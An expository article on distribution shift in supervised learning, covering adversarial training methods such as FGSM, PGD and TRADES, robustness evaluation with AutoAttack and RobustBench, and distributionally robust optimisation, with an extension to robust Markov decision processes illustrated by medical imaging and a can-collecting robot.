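# Adversarial training and distributional robustness in supervised learning, and their extension to reinforcement learning

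## Basic ideas of distribution shift, worst-case training and sequential decisions

Adversarial training and distributionally robust learning prepare a machine learning model for conditions worse than those in its training data. Adversarial training fits the model to the worst inputs that a search can find within a stated limit, such as photographs with every pixel altered slightly. Distributionally robust learning fits it to the worst data distribution within a stated set, such as the least favourable mix of patients. Both became standard tools of supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels from examples. Researchers later sought similar protection in reinforcement learning (RL), where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose a series of actions. All of this work addresses distribution shift, which is a difference between the distribution of a model's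 training data and the distribution it meets in use.

### Learning from a fixed distribution

A supervised learner receives pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. Take x to be a chest X-ray and y to be whether the patient has pneumonia. The model f_θ has adjustable parameters θ, and a loss ℓ(f_θ(x), y) measures how badly its prediction misses the label. Ordinary training chooses the θ with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

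min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

*Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1991) sets out the assumptions behind empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Inputs are drawn independently from a distribution P(x), and labels follow a conditional distribution P(y|x), both fixed but unknown. The goal is to minimise the expected loss over these distributions. Because this loss cannot be computed, ERM minimises the average loss on the training examples instead. Vapnik justifies this with a bound showing that, with high probability, the error rate on new examples exceeds the training error by at most a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows relative to the capacity of the model class. The bound holds for any distribution, provided that the training and new examples come from the same one.

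Using one hospital's classifier at another hospital breaks that condition. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network in Indiana. They trained a neural network on pooled images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia, was 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

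The fall looks like a loss of skill at reading lungs, but for the most part it probably isn't. On Mount Sinai images alone the same network scored 0.805, and on NIH images alone 0.733. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2% of images against 1.2%), so anyone who ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at a single lung, would score 0.861 on the pooled set. Networks can do this sorting: one that Zech and colleagues trained for the purpose named the right hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The hospital's visual signature was a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not under a changed distribution. When the team built training sets with a roughly tenfold difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals, scores on the pooled test images rose, and the gain did not carry over to Indiana.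 (The Indiana data held only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.815 is a loose estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885.)

Some shifts cause larger falls in accuracy. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to find tumours in tissue slides as part of *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with shifts that arose in practice. It was right on 93.2% of images from its training hospitals and 70.3% of images from a new one. But the same team found no substantial drop when they tested a model that lists the objects in driving scenes across changes of weather, time and place, and Zech and colleagues found a significant fall in only three of their five comparisons between hospitals. The problem remains after several generations of models. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) still counts shift between medical centres among the most persistent obstacles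 to clinical use.

### Four kinds of shift

Here p is the training distribution and q is the distribution in use. We can factorise p as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and q in the same two ways. The usual names for shifts depend on which factor differs between p and q.

Suppose the new hospital treats younger patients (the average age was 63 in the Mount Sinai data and 47 in the NIH data). The mix of images changes, but the probability of each label given an image stays the same, so q(x) ≠ p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x). This is called covariate shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that a predictor valid at one site is in principle valid at the other, as long as the training images cover the range found at the new site. If the model is too simple to fit that whole range, practitioners can weight each training example by q(x)/p(x), so that images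 typical of the new site count for more.

Scanner changes are harder to categorise. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists them as a cause of covariate shift. Castro and colleagues put them in a separate category, acquisition shift, because a new scanner changes how the same anatomy turns into pixels. The distinction matters if a grey patch that indicated fluid on the old scanner is an artefact on the new one, because q(y|x) has then changed as well, and reweighting old images will not repair the classifier.

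Under label shift, the prevalence of a disease changes but its appearance does not, so q(y) ≠ p(y) while q(x|y) = p(x|y). Suppose a shadow is ten times as frequent in lungs with pneumonia as in lungs without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with this shadow has an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai's rate of 34.2%, but only a 9% chance at Indiana's rate of 1.0%. A classifier that learned its probabilities in New York would therefore raise far too many alarms in Indiana. Correcting for the base rate solves this problem but does not help with a new scanner. Conversely, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reports that methods that mitigate acquisition shift fail when prevalence changes.

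Under concept shift, the same image gets a different label, so q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). The pneumonia data may well contain concept shift, because curators in Indiana assigned labels by hand from the radiologists' reports, whereas NIH and Mount Sinai extracted them from reports using different programs. Part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% could therefore reflect differences in what counted as pneumonia. There is no general defence against concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that a learner has "no possibility of behaving robustly to arbitrary changes" in the relation between inputs and labels, because the data it can learn from don't show the change. Castro and colleagues suggest recalibrating the labels or annotating the images again.

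Finally, in subpopulation shift, the data are a mixture of groups whose proportions may change after training. Mount Sinai recorded the department of origin for 31,076 of its portable X-rays, and about 7% of those came from the emergency department. If a hospital uses the classifier mostly in its emergency room, the images will be of the same kinds as in training but in different proportions. Average accuracy can completely hide poor performance on one group, so Koh and colleagues typically evaluate models in this setting by their performance on the worst group.

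### Training for the worst case

Worst-case training replaces the single training distribution with a set of them, the uncertainty set Q. The learner chooses θ to minimise a loss that an adversary maximises by choosing the distribution:

min_θ max_{q ∈ Q} E_{(x,y)∼q} [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

This is the general minimax objective. The "adversary" is only a name for the inner maximisation, and nobody need be attacking anything.

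An invented example shows how the choice of Q can change which model is preferred. Model A errs on 5% of ward images and 40% of emergency images, while model B errs on 12% and 15%. If 7% of images come from the emergency department, A's overall error is about 7.5% and B's about 12%, so ERM selects A. If Q contains every possible mix of the two groups, the adversary picks only emergency images, and B has the lower worst-case error, 15% against 40%. If Q instead limits the emergency share to at most 15%, A's worst-case error is about 10% and B's about 12%, so A is preferred again. The preferred model changes from A to B when the limit passes roughly 22%. The training data don't determine this limit, so someone has to choose it.

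*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) argues that a useful Q must cover the test distributions of interest without being so pessimistic that no single model can do well on all of it. These conditions conflict, since enlarging Q to cover more possibilities also admits distributions that no model can handle or that would never occur. Q must still be limited in some way because, as Castro and colleagues observe, learning from the training set is arguably pointless if training and test data may differ without constraint.

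The main families of methods differ in what they let the adversary change. In adversarial training it moves each input x by a perturbation δ whose size, under some norm, is at most a budget ε:

min_θ E_{(x,y)∼p} [max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Here Q is the set of distributions reachable from p by shifting every input by at most ε and leaving its label unchanged. The slightly altered inputs that fool a model are called adversarial examples. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), in its reweighting forms, leaves the inputs unchanged and varies how often each occurs, as in the example of the two departments. Neither set necessarily includes the distribution at a new hospital. A different scanner can alter an X-ray by far more than a small ε, and reweighting old X-rays cannot produce images from a scanner that took none of them. In the lecture notes *Robust Learning*, which present these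 objectives side by side, Wong (2022) remarks that natural shifts may seem the easier problem but are often hard to formulate mathematically.

### Decisions in sequence

In reinforcement learning, the adversary can also change how the world responds to the agent's actions. The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities p(s′|s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on anything earlier.

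*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. If it searches with a high battery, the battery stays high with probability α and otherwise drops to low. If it searches with a low battery, the battery stays low with probability β and otherwise runs out, in which case someone has to rescue and recharge the robot, and it receives a reward of −3. Each can it collects earns a reward of 1.

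A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. The value v_π(s) is the expected return from starting in state s and following π. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. RL looks for a policy with the highest expected return, usually from experience and without knowing the transition probabilities beforehand.

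The textbook leaves the robot's numbers as symbols. Set γ = 0.9 and α = 0.8, with an average of two cans per successful search and one per wait. Compare a bold policy, which always searches, with a cautious one, which searches when high and recharges when low. If β = 0.9, solving the Bellman equation gives the bold policy a value of 17.6 from a high battery and the cautious policy 16.9, and the bold policy is the best available. Let the battery age until β = 0.5. The bold policy drops to 13.8, while the cautious one stays at 16.9, because it never searches on a low battery and β does not affect it. A designer who knew only that β lay somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, and who wanted the best worst case, would choose caution and give up 0.7 whenever the battery was in fact good. Robust MDPs generalise this calculation. The sign of the objective flips, since return is something to maximise:

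max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} E_{π,P} [G]

with 𝒫 the uncertainty set of transition probabilities.

An agent's actions partly determine which data it sees, whereas misreading an X-ray has no effect on which image the classifier sees next. With β = 0.9, the bold robot spends two thirds of its time steps on a low battery, and the cautious robot spends one sixth. The office and the battery are the same for both robots, so the difference in their distributions of states comes only from the policy. The cautious robot also never searches on a low battery, so it collects no evidence about β and would never discover that such searches were safe.

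### From a chosen adversary to unforeseen change

The case for carrying worst-case training over from classifiers to agents, in the hope of protection against changes that nobody designed, needs three premises:

1. A bounded adversary can represent unforeseen change.
2. Training against that adversary improves behaviour under the change.
3. Sequential decision problems face changes of the same kind.

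Whether a bounded adversary can represent the change depends on Q, which we must specify before the change occurs. This seems feasible for label or subpopulation shift, since the possible mixes of known groups form a set that we can describe. It is much less clear that we can do this for a new scanner, and it is hopeless for arbitrary concept shift.

Mathematics supports part of the claim that training helps, because a model's expected loss on any distribution inside Q cannot exceed its worst-case loss over Q. This bound does not guarantee an improvement. In the two-department example, model B has by far the lower worst-case loss over all mixes, but it makes more errors than A when the emergency share is 15%. Outside Q there is no such bound, and only experiments can show whether training helped, though researchers still work on the expectation that it will. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation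 for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) combines adversarial perturbations with data augmentation, which creates extra training images by altering existing ones, and reports gains against both attacks and distribution shift on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound. Augmentation can help without any adversary, so a gain for the combination is weak evidence about the adversarial part. Koh and colleagues, however, cite findings that models can withstand artificial image corruptions and still fail on shifts between datasets.

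The vocabulary of distribution shift, at least, carries over to reinforcement learning. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) applies it to an RL controller for traffic signals whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic volume changes, the controller sees unfamiliar counts, which is covariate shift. The same counts may also lead to a different traffic pattern over the next few minutes, which the paper treats as concept shift. In an MDP, this is a change in the transition probabilities. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) measure shift in RL by the fall in expected return. They test adversarial attacks on the images an agent receives and the sudden replacement of its teammates. Attacks can reasonably be defined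 as distribution shift, but this leaves open whether an agent that withstands them would also cope with new teammates. An agent's data normally depend on the model, and Koh and colleagues excluded every setting with this dependence from their benchmark.

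## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Most work on adversarial training concerns image classifiers, but *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) traces the study of adversaries in machine learning to research on email spam filters in 2004 and 2005, almost a decade before researchers found that tiny changes to an image could fool deep networks. Some early researchers had a real opponent in mind, while others wanted protection from faults they could not predict and arrived at much the same calculation.

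### Spam, dead pixels and malware

Simple spam filters did well until spammers learned to break up suspicious words with punctuation and pad their messages with innocent words. When filters caught these tricks, spammers switched to others, as Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues recount in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). Here the classifier causes the distribution shift. Methods at the time for data that drift did not cover this case, because they assumed that the data did not change in response to the classifier.

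Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game. Their filter, a naive Bayes classifier, adds up a score for each word (the logarithm of how much more probable the word is in spam than in legitimate mail) and flags any message whose total exceeds a threshold. The spammer loses some utility with each change to a message and gains utility if the message gets through. The best attack is the set of changes that brings the total below the threshold with the least loss. If that loss exceeds the gain, the spammer leaves the message alone. A designer who knows these losses and gains can compute the same changes in advance and build a filter that is optimal against them. In experiments, this filter sometimes worked far better than an ordinary one.

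The game mostly stops after one move by each side, partly because computing a full equilibrium was infeasible. It also assumes that the spammer knows the filter exactly, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*.

There is no spammer in the problem that Globerson and Roweis (2006) pose in *Nightmare at Test Time*. A few pixels of a camera may die after training, or a word that used to indicate spam, such as "hurricane", may drop out of use. The designer cannot know which features will disappear. Training on random deletions is possible, but real failures may follow some other pattern. Globerson and Roweis therefore prepared a linear classifier for the worst deletion of up to K features from each example:

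min_w ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max_{αᵢ} [1 − yᵢ w·(xᵢ ∘ (1 − αᵢ))]₊

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1, αᵢ marks the deleted features with ones, ∘ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero. The constant C balances the penalty on errors against the penalty on large weights. The inner maximisation is easy to solve exactly because the adversary removes the K features that contribute most to the correct answer.

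In a synthetic test with 20 features, one of them highly informative, a standard classifier's error rose as that feature went missing more often, while the robust classifier's error stayed roughly constant. On handwritten digits, the adversary deleted the 50 pixels whose removal made a five look most like a three, a pattern that a failing camera would hardly ever produce. Training for the worst case meant that the designers didn't have to model how features fail, but it also prepared the classifier for much more harmful deletions than a few dead pixels.

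Early evasion attacks, which alter an input so that a trained classifier fails to detect it, worked only on linear classifiers and a few related kinds. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) extended them to any classifier with a differentiable score g(x), where a high score means "malicious". The attack starts from a malicious file x⁰ and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers g. If a step goes farther than d_max from x⁰, the attack moves back to the boundary of the permitted region. An attacker who cannot inspect the classifier can train a substitute on similar data and attack that instead. The attack easily evaded classifiers that detect malware in PDF files.

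The distance limit in this work represents the attacker's effort. It is a crude measure, and Biggio and colleagues note that someone disguising a PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove it. In later work on images, the limit came to represent how much an image could change without a person noticing.

### Images that look unchanged

It seemed safe to assume that a change too small to see would not alter what a good image classifier predicts. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this was false for deep networks. Given an image x with m pixel values and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the network answer l:

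minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

They solved this approximately with L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimiser. It succeeded on every sample they tried in every network they studied, producing altered images that were hard to tell from the originals. One network labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

Random noise is far less damaging. Noise strong enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left about half of the network's answers correct, whereas adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large left none correct. The weak spots were also not peculiar to one network. Changes computed against one small network caused a second, with layers of a different size, to err on 20.3% of digits, while random noise of greater average size caused no errors at all. (For some other pairs of models the transfer rate was only about 2%.)

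Szegedy and colleagues also tried mixing a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples into the training data to improve accuracy on ordinary images. A small network's test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% when they only penalised large weights and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error improved only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer, and searching for adversarial examples was too slow for large experiments.

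### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks were vulnerable because they were too linear. Many people had suspected that they were vulnerable because they were highly non-linear.

Small changes to many features can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's score. Suppose a hypothetical classifier has 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and predicts the positive class when its score s = w·x is above 0. An adversary that can move each feature by at most 0.02 can lower every feature with a positive weight and raise every feature with a negative one, reducing the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2. If the score is the log-odds of the positive class, a fall from 1 to −1 takes the predicted probability from 73% to 27%. If each feature instead moves by 0.02 in a random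 direction, most of the effects cancel, and the total change has a standard deviation of 0.002 × √1,000, or about 0.06. The coordinated change grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random change grows only with the square root of that number, which is why inputs with many features, such as images, are so vulnerable to adversarial changes.

For a neural network, the same reasoning holds approximately. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓℓ(f_θ(x), y). For a small perturbation δ,

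ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ≈ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ

The adversary wants the largest possible sum while keeping every |δⱼ| ≤ ε. Each term involves only one δⱼ, so it can maximise them separately. The largest value of gⱼδⱼ is ε|gⱼ|, which it reaches by setting δⱼ = ε sign(gⱼ). This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε sign(∇ₓℓ(f_θ(x), y))

The loss rises by about ε Σⱼ|gⱼ|, and the attack requires a single gradient computation. For a linear binary classifier, the step is exactly the worst perturbation in the box. One such classifier had an error rate of 1.6% in distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, which FGSM raised to 99% with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. People can still read these digits easily because they are almost purely black and white. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

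FGSM takes little computation, which made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, which they recomputed as the network changed. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, so the benefit came from choosing perturbations that increase the loss. Error on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

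*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight path from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crosses many regions in which the network follows different linear functions. FGSM paths crossed more of these regions than random paths did. This contradicts the linear explanation's assumption that the network is close to linear around each image. FGSM still works as an attack because it only needs a direction in which the loss rises.

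### Projected gradient descent and the minimax objective

FGSM turned out to be too weak an attack to train against. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no resistance to an attack that took several smaller steps.

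Mądry and colleagues started from the guarantee they wanted, which is a low loss at every point within ε of each training input. To get it, they set out to solve the minimax objective of adversarial training directly. FGSM is then a rough one-step attempt at the inner maximisation, and projected gradient descent (PGD) is a better one. PGD repeats a small gradient-sign step and, whenever it leaves the permitted box, returns to the nearest point inside, much as the malware attack did. The training algorithm processes the data in small batches:

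1. Move each image in the batch to a random starting point within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then move every pixel by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Return any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
4. Update θ by an ordinary gradient step that lowers the average loss on the perturbed images.
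5. Go on to the next batch and compute new perturbations against the updated network.

Step 4 treats the perturbations as fixed, although they would change if θ changed. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the inner maximisation is exact and the loss is smooth. The gradient at the worst perturbation then also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds for the networks being trained, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

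There is no proof that PGD finds the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. If such points exist, robustness to PGD does not guarantee robustness to every allowed perturbation.

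Their main test was on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. They trained with seven PGD steps. The network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% of images under FGSM and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images. The success of PGD training depended heavily on network size. Small networks trained this way sometimes predicted the same class for every image, even though they could learn to classify clean images well with ordinary training. PGD training also takes a lot of computation, since every update requires several extra gradient computations.

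On handwritten digits, the same approach kept accuracy at 89.3% under the strongest attack tried, with ε = 0.3. Accuracy dropped sharply when ε was slightly larger, so this network was robust only to roughly the range of perturbations it was trained on.

### What TRADES trades off

The PGD objective has no setting that determines how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

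robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the error on clean inputs. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

min_θ E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + (1/λ) max_{‖δ‖≤ε} ℓ(f_θ(x), f_θ(x + δ))]

The accuracy term rewards correct outputs on clean inputs. The stability term penalises any difference between the outputs for the clean and perturbed inputs, whether or not either is correct. A model that gives the same output for every input would reduce the stability term to zero, and only the accuracy term prevents this. Raising 1/λ puts more weight on stability.

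For a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2. Going from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. Zhang and colleagues compared TRADES with the defence of Mądry and colleagues on a larger network. The Mądry defence scored 87.3% on clean images and 47.0% under 20-step PGD. TRADES scored 84.9% and 56.6% with 1/λ = 6, and 88.6% and 49.1% with 1/λ = 1. The latter setting was slightly better than the Mądry defence on both measures, so a better training method can sometimes improve clean and robust accuracy together.

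Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a classifier must lose accuracy to gain robustness. Inputs lie on a line, and the true label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but an adversary can always move an input into the next strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The example doesn't quite match image recognition, because its adversary can reach inputs whose true label is different, whereas an imperceptible change to an image of a cat doesn't make it an image of a dog. The accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 must therefore have another cause, perhaps too little data or networks that are too small.

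More data is a plausible remedy because the stability term does not use the label y, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with extra examples labelled by a model trained in the standard way.

### Why early defences failed

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly after an attack, so a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. The digit network of Mądry and colleagues scored 93.2% against a 40-step PGD attack from one starting point, but 89.3% against one with 100 steps and 20 starting points. Some defences failed completely under stronger attacks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) used such attacks to show that defensive distillation, an early defence that existing attacks had failed to break, had only limited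 value.

The most common cause was a masked gradient, which gives an attacker no useful direction even though adversarial examples are close by. Large logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into class probabilities, are enough to cause this. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves the predicted class unchanged, but its probability rounds to 1 and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to 0, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model in which almost every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason. Dividing its logits by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, made the attack far more effective.

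Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018, whose designers claimed that they would hold even against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients of some kind, and each kind had a way round it:

- Some defences cleaned the image with an operation that has no usable derivative. Because the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker can run the operation as usual but pretend, when computing the gradient, that it leaves the image unchanged.
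- Others transformed the image at random, so that any single gradient was misleading. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Others passed the image through a long chain of computations, in which gradients shrink to nothing or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of variables that avoid the chain.

The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. They reduced four of the defences to 0% accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy.

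Simple checks would have exposed many such defences. A multi-step attack should succeed more often than a one-step attack, an attacker with full access to the model should succeed more often than one without it, and an attacker with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed. If any of these checks fails, the attack's optimisation is probably stuck and the measured robustness means little. Athalye and colleagues point out that the defender still has the harder task, because one successful attack refutes a defence, however many others have failed.

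### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a well-known 2019 checklist for testing defences, which asks researchers to adapt attacks to the defence, use several kinds of attack and check that the attacks have converged. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the checklist could test their defences incorrectly, and they blamed the amount of manual tuning. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune.

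Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with steps of 2ε and halve them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far. One version maximises the usual loss. The other uses a loss built from ratios of differences between logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, needs only the model's outputs, so it can work even when gradients are masked. Across 43 models, the new loss lowered average measured robustness from 54.0% to 48.5%, while the automatic step size lowered it by only a point or two.

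Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models with the basic version of AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. They found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Passing it is not enough to establish robustness, because its attacks cannot adapt to a defence devised after they were chosen.

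RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Both remain the field's standard tools, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

### Results in 2026 and the cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary models. The CIFAR-10 models in the comparison date from 2018 to 2024. The most robust of them at ε = 8/255 (a change of about 3% of the brightness range) scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Both figures are well above those of 2017, even though AutoAttack is a harder test than the PGD attack used then. The model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack, and its clean accuracy is below the 99.5% of the best ordinary model.

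Differences in architecture account for part of that gap in clean accuracy, so Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. In the table, ℓ∞ limits the change to each pixel and ℓ₂ limits the overall length of the change. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy, matched architecture |
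|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |

About half of the matches use a related architecture because no figure exists for the exact one. Using only exact matches narrows the range from 3.5–17.5 points to 4.0–14.0. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The averages also include old models, which obscures considerable progress, but the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 still trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.9 points.

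### An attacker or a stand-in for unknown change

Whether this loss of clean accuracy is worth accepting depends on the reason for training against an adversary. If an attacker exists, they will try to bring about the worst case. The CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Suppose that attacks always fool the ordinary network and reduce the robust network's accuracy to 45.8%. The robust network then makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 15% of the inputs. However, errors that an attacker chooses may be much more harmful than ordinary ones, and then a lower share would justify the defence.

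The security case also requires that the budget resemble what attackers can really do. Dalvi and colleagues limited their spammer by the cost of changes and the value of a delivered message. A real attacker on an image classifier need not stay within 8/255 per pixel, and Athalye and colleagues note that training against ℓ∞ perturbations gives only limited protection against attacks that use other distance measures. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case over all of these, the models did worse than random guessing. This is a severe standard, but it is relevant to security because an attacker needs only one weak spot.

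When the goal is reliability, the adversary stands in for changes that the designer cannot list, rather than for someone who chooses the perturbation. Globerson and Roweis made this argument about dead pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues also argued from reliability that, because a camera that stores 256 brightness levels discards any smaller difference, a classifier has no good reason to change its answer when every pixel moves by less than one level. But they acknowledged that adversarial inputs are unlikely to occur naturally, and valued them for exposing flaws in what the network had learned. Early results were encouraging because adversarial training slightly lowered the error on ordinary digits. It has usually raised the error on ordinary photographs, however, which makes it harder to believe that the training generally corrects flaws in what the network has learned.

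A small ε can exclude the kind of change that matters for reliability. Suppose the classifier with 1,000 features reads X-rays, and 20 of its features respond to a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of each image. At another hospital the marker is absent, and each of those features moves by 1 in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 20 × 0.1 × 1 = 2, the same drop as under the coordinated attack, but each of the 20 features has moved 50 times the adversary's limit of ε = 0.02.

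## Training against the worst distribution in a set

The budget ε in adversarial training applies to every image separately, so it excludes the missing hospital marker. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead limits the change in the data as a whole. The learner minimises its expected loss under the worst distribution in an uncertainty set Q. Researchers in supervised learning have mostly built Q by letting the adversary reweight existing examples, move them, or change the proportions of known groups. This choice largely decides what the training protects against, and one popular choice can give no protection.

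### Three uncertainty sets

An f-divergence measures how unevenly q reweights p. It takes the ratio r = q/p at each example and averages a convex function of it, written h here because f_θ is the model:

D(q‖p) = E_p[h(r)], with h(1) = 0

Choosing h(r) = r log r gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and h(r) = (r − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence. The uncertainty set contains every q with D(q‖p) ≤ δ. J. Andrew Bagnell, who had earlier worked on uncertain MDPs, used a set of this kind for supervised learning in 2005. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that when the adversary chooses q, it is in effect choosing weights r(x, y) on the losses, with an average weight of 1. The adversary cannot give any weight to an input that has zero probability under p, so with a finite training set it can only reweight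 the existing examples.

For the KL divergence, the worst-case weights have a simple formula. In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020) penalize the adversary for divergence instead of capping it, which makes the weight of example i proportional to exp(βLᵢ), where Lᵢ is the example's current loss and β sets the adversary's strength. At β = 1, an example with a loss of 2.1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1. Recomputing every loss at every step would take far too long, so their algorithm samples examples according to the last loss it recorded for each. The benefit on brain tumour scans was modest, with the interquartile range of accuracy scores across patients shrinking by 2% for two of the tumour regions.

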